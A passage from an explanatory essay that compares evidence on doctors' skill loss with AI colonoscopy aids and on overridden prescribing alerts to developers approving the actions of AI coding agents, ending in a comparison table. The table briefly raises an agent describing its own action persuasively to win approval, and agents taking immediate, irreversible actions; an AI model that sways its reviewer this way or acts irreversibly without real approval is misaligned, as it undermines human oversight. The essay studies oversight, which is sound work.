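AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were clearly better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. For experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after the AI was removed, with a plausible range from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. In the Polish study, the odds were an estimated 31 percent lower. The Norwegian result is therefore consistent with a modest loss but not with one that large, although the two studies counted different growths.

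Both results could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. However, the doctors in their trial gained experience as it went on, which could have hidden a loss.

Developers who use agents every day are more like the Polish doctors, because they have no long break to recover. But the colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors found growths without AI, whereas an agent's user needs a different skill, finding mistakes in what the AI produced. Researchers could measure that skill by testing the same developers on comparable planted errors before they start using an agent and again a year later, alongside a group that doesn't use one.

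### The conditions compared

| Condition | Clinic | AI review | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Prescribers have trained in the decision | Users may not understand the command or the field | Results from doctors are probably too optimistic for non-experts |
| Outcomes | Harm is rare, delayed and hard to trace | Some failures appear at once and others stay hidden | Users may learn faster about visible damage, but passing tests can give false confidence |
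| Ownership | Prescribers usually check their own plan, though juniors often enter a senior's | Users check the agent's plan and vary in how far they answer for it | Juniors entering a senior's orders are the closer comparison |
| Later checks | A pharmacist and a nurse often follow | Code may get tests and review, but a command runs at once | A careless click on a command has less behind it than a careless override |
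| Stability of knowledge | Drug dangers change slowly | Models change with each update | Trust based on past experience expires sooner |
| Volume and speed | Alerts are short and limited by the pace of ordering | There is more to read, and agents work faster than people | Overload may be worse, but agent work can more often wait |
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel an order until the patient takes the drug | Most edits are easy to undo, but a few actions are immediate and final | "Approve now, check later" suits edits but not irreversible actions |
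| Wording of the request | People write the warning in advance | The agent may describe its own action | Override studies can't measure the effect of a persuasive request |
| Skill | The doctor still chooses the treatment | The agent does work that the user once practised | Alert studies say little about skill loss, and the colonoscopy evidence is mixed |
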